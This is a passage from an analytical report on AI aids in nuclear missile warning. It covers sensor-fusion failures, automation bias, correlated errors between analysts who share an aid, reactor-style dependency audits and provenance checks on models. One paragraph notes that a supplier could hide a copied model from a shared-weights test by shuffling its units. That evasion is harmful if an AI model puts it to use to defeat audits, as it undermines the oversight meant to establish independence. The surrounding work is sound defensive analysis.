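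| Mostly night-time scenes | Existing | 69.3 | 15.0 |
| Mostly night-time scenes | Redesigned | 69.3 | 55.5 |
| A second collection | Existing | 26.9 | 46.6 |
| A second collection | Redesigned | 41.0 | 51.4 |

With both sensors, the existing detector scored 69.6 on the night-time images, only 0.3 points more than with infrared alone. It was in effect an infrared detector, even though it had two sensors. Darkness is only part of the explanation. The redesigned detector scored 55.5 on the same visible-light images, so they contained useful information that the existing detector had not learned to use.

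A small loss of accuracy when a sensor fails can therefore mean that the system is robust, or that it made little use of that sensor. In *Selection, Not Fusion* (2026), a system that estimated distances from camera and radar data became only 3.3% less accurate when the researchers removed the radar. This is good if the goal is to keep working without radar. But radar had only a narrow influence on the system's output, so the output was weak evidence that the radar data supported it.

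Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning A Robust RGB-Thermal Detector for Extreme Modality Imbalance* that an existing pedestrian detector had a miss rate of 6.6% with both cameras, 17.8% without the visible-light camera, and 46.7% without the thermal camera. Their own detector, trained partly on deliberately degraded images, had a lower miss rate without the thermal camera, at 31.4%, but a slightly higher one with both cameras, at 8.6%.

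A sensor that sends bad data can be harder to handle than one that sends nothing. In *TriNetra*, Bhise (2026) corrupted the thermal images in a detector that scored 70.0% when both cameras worked. The score dropped to 29.2% when the model used the thermal data in full, and to 43.6% when it weighted them by estimated image quality. Excluding the thermal data gave only 25.0%, so even corrupted images were better than none.

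*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a similar idea in simulated driving, with a camera and a laser rangefinder. When the camera data was corrupted, a model that gave both sensors equal weight scored 14.7 out of 100 for driving, and a model that used only the camera scored 18.4. Adding the undamaged rangefinder had not helped, though the difference between the two scores is well within the variation between runs. A model that reduced the weight of unreliable data scored 42.6.

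These quality checks test for visible damage, but they miss some of it. Bhise's quality score did not change when the two cameras were misaligned, and the reliability estimate used by Tao and colleagues barely changed when they altered the camera's colours. Both checks might also miss false data that looked normal, such as the simulated attack that entered NORAD's computers in November 1979.

Adding a sensor can also make good data less useful. In the deer study, the visible camera alone identified 92.3% of the clear images of roe deer correctly, and the thermal camera alone identified 7.7%. The model that combined both cameras identified 69.2%. In *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a false object in the radar data became a false person in the fused output, but the tracker also missed fewer real objects and kept working when either sensor failed.

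Other fused models lose little when one sensor deteriorates. *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports a drone-detection score of 88.0 with good images, 87.0 with degraded visible-light images and 82.7 with degraded infrared images. Whether a model can withstand a failed sensor therefore depends on how it is designed and trained, and developers have to test for it.

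### What separate verdicts would miss

The best argument for fusion is that some targets are too faint for either sensor to identify alone. In the deer study, for example, the combined model correctly identified seven of eight adult males, while either camera alone identified only two. Both cameras' separate classifiers labeled three of those seven "female", so comparing their outputs could not have corrected the errors. The antlers left faint traces in both sets of images, which only the combined model could put together.

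The same study shows the value of requiring sensors to agree. The two cameras produced 94 tracks in total. Pairing the tracks that matched across cameras gave 30 confirmed tracks, all of real animals. Of the 34 tracks without a match, one was real, a male deer that the thermal camera never detected. Requiring agreement therefore removed all the false tracks but also one real deer, and missing a real target would be more serious in a nuclear warning system.

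An idealised calculation shows the same trade-off for missile warning. Suppose each of two sensors produces a reading that averages 0 for harmless events and 4 for attacks, with a standard deviation of 1 and independent random errors. One rule raises an alarm only if both readings are high, while a fusion rule adds the readings and raises an alarm if the total is high. If designers set the thresholds so that each rule gives one false alarm per million ordinary harmless events, the first rule detects 67% of attacks and the fusion rule detects 82%.

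Now suppose that a reflection the designers did not anticipate produces an infrared reading of 7 and does not affect the radar. The rule that adds the readings raises a false alarm 61% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the rule that requires both to be high. Fusion does better than separate verdicts on the events its designers had in mind, but worse when a single sensor is badly wrong for a reason nobody considered.

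A warning system can use both joint and separate models. A joint model could find and track faint objects, while the system used separate infrared and radar classifiers, trained on different data, to confirm an attack. If only the joint model raised an alarm, the crew would look more closely but would not count it as two detections. This would keep much of fusion's value for early detection, but a missile that only the joint model could recognise would remain unconfirmed.

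### Chinese research on fused missile recognition

The question is already part of a debate about China's nuclear forces. China has the infrared satellites and large radars needed to confirm an attack by two physical methods. But in an April study for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, Richter and Tom (2026) conclude from Chinese writings that China probably does not require such confirmation before a nuclear counterstrike (*Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*).

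Richter and Tom cite a study by researchers from a missile test complex in Xinjiang, which sought faster and more automated recognition of ballistic missiles by combining data from several sensors. Two other papers, by authors with military affiliations, used AI-assisted models to fuse measurements from several sensors into one output. Richter and Tom argue that fused results can make it hard to trace a detection back to a particular sensor. A commander who cannot trace it cannot tell whether two kinds of sensor support the alarm or one has failed. They also think that operators under pressure to launch before missiles arrive might rely on a high-confidence fused result instead of waiting for two separate assessments.

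They find a wider preference for technical solutions and speed. Some Chinese analysts expect AI to distinguish real alarms from false ones and so give leaders more time. They cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI that found the main worry was false negatives, which in missile warning would mean missed attacks. But Chinese researchers have also studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them, and one expert used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation.

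Richter and Tom acknowledge the benefits of fusion, which can reduce the effect of errors in one sensor and keep a system working if a sensor fails. They also say that research on fusion does not prove that China lacks a two-sensor requirement, and that secrecy makes it hard to judge with high confidence. They name three signs that would point the other way:

- Fused results have only an advisory role.
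- Separate algorithms assess the data from each type of sensor.
- Political leaders pay more attention to the risk of false alarms in early warning.

They found few of these signs in Chinese publications.

That absence is weak evidence, because a government could keep such safeguards secret. The evidence about fusion is also thin. Two of the three papers share authors and describe the same type of model, and all three are several years old. Research on recognising ballistic missiles could equally serve missile defence, which is how Richter and Tom interpret Chinese work on detecting cruise missiles and stealth aircraft. The Pentagon has requested software that fuses radar, imagery and intelligence, yet the United States still requires two independent detections for nuclear warning, so pursuing fusion does not rule out such a requirement. The Chinese papers are evidence of interest in fused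 recognition, but not of what a Chinese commander would see during an alert.

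## How a shared AI aid affects separate analysts

A radar crew and an infrared crew can examine different data and still make the same mistake if both consult one AI aid. The aid might score each event, summarise earlier reports or highlight one track on a crowded screen. The more often the crews accept the aid's mistakes, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they are right.

### Three ways a second check can weaken

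*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead an analyst to accept a wrong recommendation, such as a "missile" label on a patch of reflected sunlight, which researchers call an error of commission. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which the analyst fails to search for what the aid leaves out. If the aid highlights four tracks, for example, analysts may not look closely at a fifth.

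Even without AI, an analyst may relax because someone else is checking. Scott Sagan described this problem in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which examined the rush to add guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued that extra guards could reduce security in three ways. A common-mode error could defeat every layer of protection, for example if one of the new guards was working for the attackers. Guards could shirk because they expected others to be vigilant. Managers who felt safer could take more risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

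Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a simplified guard force as its numbers grew, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. Nobody appears to have tested shirking or overcompensation among warning crews, but a shared aid could encourage both. Each post might assume that another had checked the raw data, and a commander who saw three posts agree might cut short the conference that would have exposed a mistake.

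### How often people accept wrong advice

In the largest experiment on a military task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the recommendation was right.

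Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% among those who knew least about AI, peaked at 25% among those who knew a little more, and fell to 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But participants had identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to doubt their first answer.

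Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for practice scores and other differences. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as well tested, but this description made little difference to the public.

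In about 45% of all AI-advised trials, people in both groups kept their first answer after correct AI advice. Kahn and colleagues count these trials as *algorithm aversion*, the rejection of good automated advice. Judging by the number of trials, however, this count appears to include people who already agreed with the advice, so real rejection was probably much rarer.

Radiologists have accepted wrong advice far more often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

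| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience sometimes protects people from an AI aid's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

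Less expert users do not always rely heavily on AI either. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing court cases. Users caught most of the assistant's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its wrong advice.

### From one misled analyst to two

These acceptance rates can be turned into rates of joint error. Suppose two analysts at separate posts each give a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, independently of each other. They then receive the same aid, which also gives a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000. When the aid is right, each analyst now errs only once in 10,000 events. When it gives a false alarm, each accepts it with probability f, independently of the other. Then

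joint false-alarm rate ≈ 0.001 × f² + 0.0001²

The table uses three values of f from the experiments. As in earlier examples, the prior odds of attack are one in a million, and the two analysts would both report 98% of real attacks.

| Chance that each analyst accepts a false alarm from the aid | False alarms by each analyst, per million harmless events | Joint false alarms per million | Probability of attack after both report one |
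|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 1,000 | 1 | 49% |
| 8% (cadets) | 180 | 6.4 | 13% |
| 55% (very experienced radiologists) | 650 | 303 | 0.3% |
| 80% (inexperienced radiologists) | 900 | 640 | 0.2% |

In every case, the aid makes each analyst more accurate but makes agreement between analysts less informative. Joint false alarms would be more common than before unless each analyst accepted no more than about 3% of the aid's false alarms. Because the acceptance rate, f, is squared, halving it cuts joint errors to about a quarter, so even a partial improvement in how crews treat the aid's advice is worthwhile.

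The calculation exaggerates the harm if the analysts misjudged the same events before they had the aid. An aid that corrected those shared mistakes could make the analysts more independent.

### A direct measurement of shared errors

Very few studies have measured whether people's errors become more alike when they use the same aid. The clearest, *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that errors became less alike. The researchers randomly assigned 336 medical trainees in China to four groups of 84, who learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. One group had AI assistance during a 25-minute workshop, another while diagnosing 30 test scans, a third during both and the fourth not at all. The AI classified 25 of the 30 test scans correctly, and the researchers warned trainees that it could be wrong.

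For each error a trainee made, He and colleagues counted how many of the other 83 trainees in the group had misjudged the same scan. They also simulated majority votes by three-person committees and compared their accuracy with the accuracy expected if errors were independent.

| AI assistance | Individual accuracy | Others wrong on the same scan, average | Vote's shortfall from independence |
|---|---|---|---|
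| None | 67.8% | 47.1 | 5.1 points |
| During diagnosis | 75.5% | 25.7 | 2.3 points |
| During training | 71.0% | 41.3 | 6.4 points |
| During both | 81.3% | 21.2 | 2.0 points |

Trainees who make fewer errors will share fewer by chance, but that explains only part of the improvement. The averages imply an error correlation of roughly 0.36 without AI and 0.09 when trainees used AI during diagnosis. Unaided novices tended to fail on the same difficult scans, and the AI got many of those right.

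The trainees also resisted the AI's mistakes. They were wrong in 33% of their judgements on the five scans that the AI misclassified, compared with 23% on the scans it got right, so the AI's mistakes did little to make trainees err on the same scans. In the mammogram experiment, by contrast, wrong suggestions raised inexperienced readers' error rate from about 20% to 80%, which would make many readers err on the same images.

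This is counter-evidence, but it comes from beginners who misjudged a third of the scans without help. They had many shared mistakes for the AI to remove, while a skilled warning crew may have few. When trainees used AI only during diagnosis, their overall accuracy improved, but they detected about 71% of cancers, down from 79%. The common-error figures combine misses and false positives, so they don't show whether the additional misses were shared. Because the committee members never met, the experiment could not detect shirking.

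Trainees who had used AI only in the workshop became more accurate individually, but their votes fell slightly further below the independent rate. Crews trained on the same AI simulator could therefore share some of its tendencies, even at posts without AI. When people use the aid seems to matter as much as whether they share it. In a second experiment with 240 other trainees, He and colleagues found that AI help on the first 15 scans reduced common errors on the next 15, which the trainees diagnosed unaided.

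### Whether shared model errors have reached human forecasters

Theodor Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, published in May 2026, looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the public forecasting site Metaculus, all with known answers. Correlations between the errors of each pair of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and removing 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

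The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Any two models' errors on a question therefore include the same outcome, which raises their correlation. Two people who picked probabilities at random would have an error correlation of about 0.75 if half the events happened. The models may well share mistakes, since all three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, but these correlations cannot be used in the earlier formula for joint errors.

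Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He compared the site's combined human forecast just before the release with the first one recorded after 1 February 2023. The human forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But they had also moved towards the truth, and after he controlled for that, the shift towards the models' answers was no longer statistically significant (coefficient 0.023, 95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073).

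A third test compared patterns of bias across five subjects, including economics and technology. Before ChatGPT, human biases already closely resembled the models' (a correlation of 0.87). Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what would be expected if people were copying the models, but with only five subjects the change was not statistically significant. Spiro attributes the earlier resemblance to the models having learned existing human biases from their training data.

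These results only weakly support the view that transmission was limited. The second test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. The three models came out in 2024, so nobody could have consulted them in early 2023. The test assumes that the first version of ChatGPT would have pushed forecasters in the same direction as these models would have.

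Spiro's explanation still matters for warning. If a classifier and a crew were both trained on the same mistaken intelligence about a foreign missile, the crew might confirm the classifier's error without being influenced by the classifier.

### Procedures that keep judgements separate

One remedy is to have each analyst make a judgement before seeing the AI's advice. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) points out that this can preserve an extra piece of evidence, but that early advice can supply knowledge the analyst lacks. It also recommends recording the first judgement and when the advice appeared. Without that record, two matching reports could mean the analysts made the same mistake separately or that one copied the other.

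People who make a judgement before seeing an AI's answer can still change a right answer to a wrong one. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted radiographs and then saw an AI's verdict. Wrong feedback reduced their accuracy by 4.8 points, and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. A commander should therefore receive both an analyst's first judgement and the revised one.

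The record should also cover confidence and recommended action, because an aid's advice can change these without changing the classification. When radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* changed only their confidence, they did so mainly because they trusted the AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents who had classified a case correctly still followed a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of their decisions about what to do next. A warning officer could likewise identify an event as harmless but still recommend an alert because the aid's score was high.

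A second remedy is to keep analysts from seeing one another's answers. The formulas in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) show how copying makes a majority vote less accurate. If three people are each right 80% of the time and judge independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If the second and third copy the first person half the time, the vote is right 82.4% of the time, which is hardly better than one person.

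Breast screening in England provides a large real-world comparison because two readers examine each woman's mammograms. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied 1.12 million women at 43 centres. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests after her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see the first reader's decision and 69.8% if they could not. Cases normally went to review only when the readers disagreed, so some of the extra agreement probably removed a useful check.

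Hiding the first reader's decision from the second made no clear difference to the number of cancers found. Centres that hid it may have differed in other ways, since their first readers also recalled fewer women for further tests. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found more agreement when the first reader was the more experienced, but no harm to overall results. In missile warning, hiding judgements may matter most when a junior officer would otherwise see a senior officer's verdict.

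The AI can also serve as a separate reader instead of an adviser. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* replaced one of two human readers with AI in a retrospective study of 275,900 mammograms. Cancer detection and recall rates were no worse than with two human readers, within a set margin, and the workload fell by between 30% and 44.8%. In missile warning, the same arrangement would mean comparing the model's verdict with that of an analyst who had not seen it.

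That separation disappears if the analyst sees the AI's verdict first. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist made the final decision after either an AI or another radiologist had read the images. Final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. The AI was the weaker first reader, and its mistakes seem to have influenced the radiologist who was supposed to catch them.

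*Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person breaks any tie. Across ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people AI advice, mainly because people rarely changed their minds when correct advice contradicted them. But people were better at rejecting the AI's wrong answers when it advised them. When they judged separately, they often made the same wrong choice as the AI, and because the two agreed, the second person was not consulted. If the main concern in a warning system is rare errors by the aid, higher average accuracy might be the wrong reason to choose this procedure.

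Less evidence supports giving each post a different aid. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) cites earlier research finding that advice helped most when the advisers were independent, and that agreement among several advisers could pressure people to conform. Separately built models often share errors, so using different aids may reduce the problem less than it appears to. Showing an aid to only one post is simpler. The other post loses the aid's help but can still disagree when the aid misleads the first.

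When warning time is short, whether analysts judge in parallel or in sequence matters more than how many judgements they make. Working separately adds no delay if they judge in parallel, but both posts need enough staff. An initial judgement took at most ten seconds in the aircraft experiment, but a real track may need much longer. Calling in a tiebreaker adds the time of another full judgement unless that person has been watching from the start. In a submarine-launched attack, a 30-second delay could use up a sixth of the roughly three minutes leaders have to decide.

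### How warning crews differ from the people studied

Warning crews train for one job, know their sensors and follow procedures. They also know, as officers did in 1980, that almost every alarm is false. All this should make them harder to mislead than students or members of the public. The cadets' results suggest the same, though cadets are not warning officers and none of them faced a possible nuclear attack.

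Reliable aids may reduce that advantage. In the aircraft, mammogram and CT experiments, the AI was wrong on between a sixth and a half of cases, so participants had many chances to notice its mistakes. A warning aid might go months without an obvious mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew could therefore monitor a reliable aid less closely, even though its rare mistakes are harder to anticipate.

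Training does not reliably prevent operators from trusting an automated system too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification, along with a practice of defaulting to automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, under extreme stress, rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down, according to Kahn and colleagues.

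## Auditing independence by tracing what channels share

Keeping analysts apart gives little protection if their tools share a flaw, and analysts seldom know how a contractor built their tools. An auditor can look for shared dependencies by listing everything each channel relies on and checking for items that appear on more than one list. This method doesn't require data on joint errors, which may be too rare to count.

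### The dependency inventory

The inventory for a warning channel has to trace its origins much further back than an ordinary supplier list, which names the contractor and the product. It would cover the sensor, the recorded launches, the simulator and the intelligence it was based on, the labels and the people who assigned them, the base model, and the code and any AI used to help write it. It would also cover the subcontractors, the computers or cloud service, the service that delivers updates, and the team that tested the result. Each entry needs a version and an origin, because suppliers can sell the same thing under different names.

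Building one register that lists the channels using each component is more efficient than comparing channels in pairs. Eight channels form 28 pairs, but the register would immediately show if one simulator had supplied training data for three of the channels. The auditor needs to know about such groups because, as Chen proved for AI models, correlations between pairs aren't enough to work out how often a larger group fails together.

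In the following invented example, contractor A supplies a tool that classifies infrared tracks, and contractor B supplies one for radar tracks.

| Component | A's infrared tool | B's radar tool | What tracing reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Satellites | Ground radar | Different physics |
| Recorded launches | Satellite archive | Radar archive | Different measurements of many of the same launches |
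| Simulated launches | Bought from a data company | "Generated in house" | One simulator produced both sets |
| Base model | Commercial product | "Built in house" | Both descend from one freely available model |
| Labels | A's analysts | B's analysts | Different people, same government guide |
| Computers | Government data centre | Commercial cloud | Different |
| Updates | Model vendor | B's own engineers | Different |
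| Testing | Government team | Government team | Same team |

The test team is the only direct supplier the two tools share. B's engineers answered sincerely: they called the simulator's output their own because they ran the simulator themselves, and they thought of the base model as theirs because they had retrained it so heavily. The auditor finds the overlap only by asking who wrote the simulator and which weights the training started from.

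The next step is to assume each shared item is wrong and trace the effects. If the simulator cuts off a missile's motor too early, both tools might mistake the real, faster missile for a satellite launch, and the system would miss an attack. If the base model handles gaps in data badly, both tools could fail whenever readings drop out. An error in the labelling guide could lead both tools to treat the same ambiguous launches as harmless. The test team can leave the same gap in both sets of tests, although it can't introduce an error into either tool.

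Engineers should address the shared simulator before the shared base model, because a broadly trained base model sometimes reduced joint failures in the image experiments described earlier. B could retrain its tool on output from a second simulator, ideally one built from separate intelligence. If no separate intelligence exists, engineers could keep a conventional program that predicts the impact point from the radar's own measurements and show its result beside the classifier's.

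An inventory shows where joint errors could start but not how often they occur, so it can't provide the beta factor or the error correlation. A shared component may never cause an error, and Eckhardt and Lee showed that two channels with nothing in common can still fail together on events that are hard for every channel.

### How reactor engineers look for shared failures

Civil nuclear power has long used a form of this audit. A reactor protection system monitors quantities such as pressure and neutron flux and shuts the reactor down when they become unsafe. It has several redundant channels, which may all run the same software. Preckshot explains why this worried regulators in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, a 1994 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). With older analogue equipment, engineers could usually assume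 that common-mode failures would come from slow processes such as corrosion, but a software defect can be present in every channel from the first day.

The method grew out of a 1979 review of a single protection system. In the early 1990s, an independent contractor working for the NRC applied it to three General Electric and Westinghouse designs, and another manufacturer used it on its own design.

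The analyst first divides the system into *blocks*. A block is the smallest part whose internal failures, including software errors, should not spread to other equipment. A computer is a typical block. No block can consist of software alone, because a defect in one small routine can make the whole computer fail. Preckshot is also sceptical of claims that an operating system makes two programs on one computer independent by keeping them apart, since those claims depend on the operating system working. The same objection applies to two warning classifiers that run on one cloud service.

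The analyst then decides which blocks are effectively identical and which are diverse, and assumes that a common failure disables the identical ones together. For each accident in the plant's safety report, the analyst works out what would still protect the plant. Preckshot considers it impossible and unnecessary to list every possible software error, since many different errors produce the same wrong output.

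The results must meet physical limits. For faults that operators expect at some point in a plant's life, the radiation dose must not exceed 10% of a regulatory limit, and the reactor's coolant boundary must hold. For the severe accidents the plant's design must allow for, the dose may reach the full limit, but the coolant boundary and the containment must both hold.

The rule the NRC approved in 1993 required designers to provide a *diverse means* of protecting the plant if a safety function could fail in this way. The diverse means could perform the same function or a different one, but designers had to document why the same failure was unlikely to affect it. The control room also needed displays and manual controls independent of the safety computers.

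The NRC relaxed the rule in 2023. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the agency's guidance for reviewers, explains that designers can now rely on measures other than diversity or show that a common failure would not add significantly to the plant's risk. If the failure is significant and the other measures are inadequate, the plant must still have a diverse means. Reviewers also check whether an application identifies shared resources and connections, and whether a change would make systems less independent. The guidance is not binding, but applicants who depart from it must explain how their approach satisfies the regulations.

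### Six kinds of diversity

Preckshot lists six kinds of diversity. The last column of the table suggests an equivalent for missile warning.

| Kind | Reactor example | Possible equivalent in missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Different staff calibrate redundant instruments | Different analysts label infrared and radar data |
| Design | Different approaches to one problem | A trained classifier in one channel and fixed rules in the other |
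| Software | Separate teams write separate programs | Separate teams, code and training data |
| Functional | A system with another purpose also cools the reactor | Sensors that detect nuclear explosions |
| Signal | Neutron flux and pressure | Heat and radar echoes |
| Equipment | Different kinds of computer | Different processors and cloud hosts |

The functional example, an American satellite system described by Hayes, detects nuclear explosions. It can confirm an attack even if the launch sensors missed it, but only after a weapon has gone off.

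None of the six kinds of diversity in the 1994 report specifically covers training data. An auditor could make it a separate category, so that a contractor couldn't claim software diversity just because different teams had trained their models on the same examples.

Preckshot also warns against diversity in name only. Two manufacturers may use the same chips, or even buy the same circuit board from a third company and put their own labels on it. Two AI vendors can likewise sell products built on the same base model. Another doubtful claim of diversity came from relay systems, in which one circuit acted when its power came on and another when its power went off. In software, a programmer can create that difference with a single instruction that reverses a signal. A contractor's claim to have added diversity by giving the same model a different prompt might be similarly weak.

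*Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (Wood, Belles and colleagues, 2010) sets out strategies for choosing among kinds of diversity and includes a way to calculate how much diversity a system has. The NRC intends the report for plants where an assessment has already shown that a safety system needs diversity. In its 2024 guidance, the NRC warns that nobody has benchmarked the calculation method and that it should not be the sole justification for a design. A similar score for missile warning could easily mislead, because two tools that differ in nine components out of ten might still miss the same attack through the one they share.

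*An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to common-cause failures between different systems. It groups components by the *coupling mechanisms* they share, such as a common input, functional requirement or design. This is closer to the case of missile warning, where the infrared and radar channels are different systems rather than copies of one. Shorthill and colleagues also investigated whether generative AI could help with diversity assessments. It could save an auditor a lot of reading, but a model that helped write the warning software might overlook the same mistakes again when auditing it.

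### Where the reactor method would need to change

A reactor designer can judge a common failure by its physical consequences, but missile warning has no published equivalent of radiation dose limits. Someone would have to set tolerable rates of joint false alarms and missed attacks before an auditor could decide whether two channels were independent enough.

The two kinds of error are also harder to balance in missile warning than in reactor safety. The NRC considers both the loss of a safety function and its activation when nothing is wrong, which correspond to a missed attack and a false alarm. An unnecessary shutdown costs money and strains the plant, but it generally leaves the reactor in a safe state, whereas a warning system has no such safe default.

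Reactor analysts also work through a defined list of accidents. An enemy could learn which attacks a warning auditor had listed and choose a different one.

The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States state in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024) that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They add that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety. Confidence may have to come from the surrounding design, for example from conventional software that limits what the AI can do or an independent system that can cope if the AI fails.

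That statement makes the NRC's 2023 option harder to use for AI. To show that a common failure adds little risk, a designer would normally estimate how likely it is. Without a credible estimate, the designer can still use the older method, which is to assume that the AI fails and show that the plant remains safe. For missile warning, the equivalent would be to assume that every classifier with the same simulator is wrong about the same launch, then check what evidence the commander would have left.

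The three regulators expect diversity, redundancy and separation to remain useful for AI, and warn that one AI system installed at several plants could fail at all of them. Their paper sets out principles but creates no requirement or formal guidance.

They also classify AI uses by how serious a failure would be and how autonomous the AI is. In the most demanding category, a failure could significantly affect safety, and people may not have time to verify an output before it is acted on. A warning classifier could belong in this category even if a person approves every report, because the few minutes available in a submarine-launched attack might be enough to approve the classifier's answer but not to check it.

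They also worry about reuse, as when a computer-vision model that detects fires in an ordinary building is moved to a room with safety equipment, where conditions differ from those in its training data. A dependency inventory should therefore record what each model was originally built for. A base model that works well on commercial radar may have learned little that applies to ballistic missiles, and several contractors could make the same mistake of building on it.

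Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a later report for the British regulator, recommends analysing the whole system around an AI component, including its operators, before the component itself. Adelard considers assuring a system that keeps learning in service infeasible in most cases, because any later change in behaviour would also have to be safe. It also expects commercial software to contain more and more code written by language models, which is another reason for the inventory to cover coding tools.

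### Records of where a model came from

The audit depends on *provenance*, the record of where a model's data, code, weights and later changes came from. For conventional software, developers can provide a *software bill of materials*, which lists a program's packages and their versions. An equivalent for AI would add the base model, the training and fine-tuning data, the training code and any other model that produced examples or labels. A separate record for each data set would give its origin, how people labelled it, the version of any simulator used, and known gaps.

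Such records are limited by what suppliers know and disclose. Contractor B could have filled in every field honestly and still wrongly listed the base model as "built in house". An auditor therefore needs a way to check the records against the software.

The simplest check is to compare the model files' *cryptographic hashes*, short fingerprints calculated from each file's contents. If two files have the same fingerprint, they are almost certainly identical. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint completely, so this method won't reveal that two fine-tuned models have the same ancestor.

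*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) considers statistical tests of whether two models started training from separate random weights. The tests rely on the fact that an engineer can reorder the units in a layer of a neural network without changing the model's answers, as long as the connections move with them. Random starting weights give no unit a special place, so if two models began separately, unit 17 in one should be no more like unit 17 in the other than like unit 304. Fine-tuning usually changes weights without reordering the units, so two descendants of one base model still tend to match unit by unit.

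An auditor can measure the similarity between two models, then randomly shuffle the units of one model and measure it again. After N shuffles,

p = (1 + b) / (1 + N)

where b is the number of shuffles that give a similarity at least as high as the original order. If the models started independently and training treated all units alike, a small p is unlikely. With 9,999 shuffles and no match as good as the original, p is 0.0001, which is strong evidence of shared ancestry.

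An auditor who tests many models needs a strict threshold. Eight independent models form 28 pairs, and if the auditor flags any pair with p at or below 0.01, the chance of falsely flagging at least one is roughly one in four, treating the 28 tests as independent. A large p doesn't prove that two models are unrelated. A supplier could hide a copied model by shuffling its units before delivery, which would defeat this simple test without affecting the model's performance. The auditor would then need a stronger test that first matches units by how they respond to the same inputs.

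The more serious limitation for missile warning is that the test covers only starting weights, not what the models learned afterwards. If two contractors start with separate random weights but train on the same flawed simulations, their models should pass. A model trained to imitate another's answers can also pass, even though it may have copied the other's mistakes. The table compares the three checks, assuming that auditors can access the files and that the records have not been falsified.

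| What two channels share | File fingerprint | Test of shared weights | Data record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model file | Detects it | Detects it | Shows the same data |
| One base model, fine-tuned separately | Misses it | Usually detects it | Shows it if the record includes the base model |
| One model trained on the other's answers | Misses it | Misses it | Shows it if the record names the other model |
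| One simulator, models trained separately | Misses it | Misses it | Shows it if the record names the simulator |
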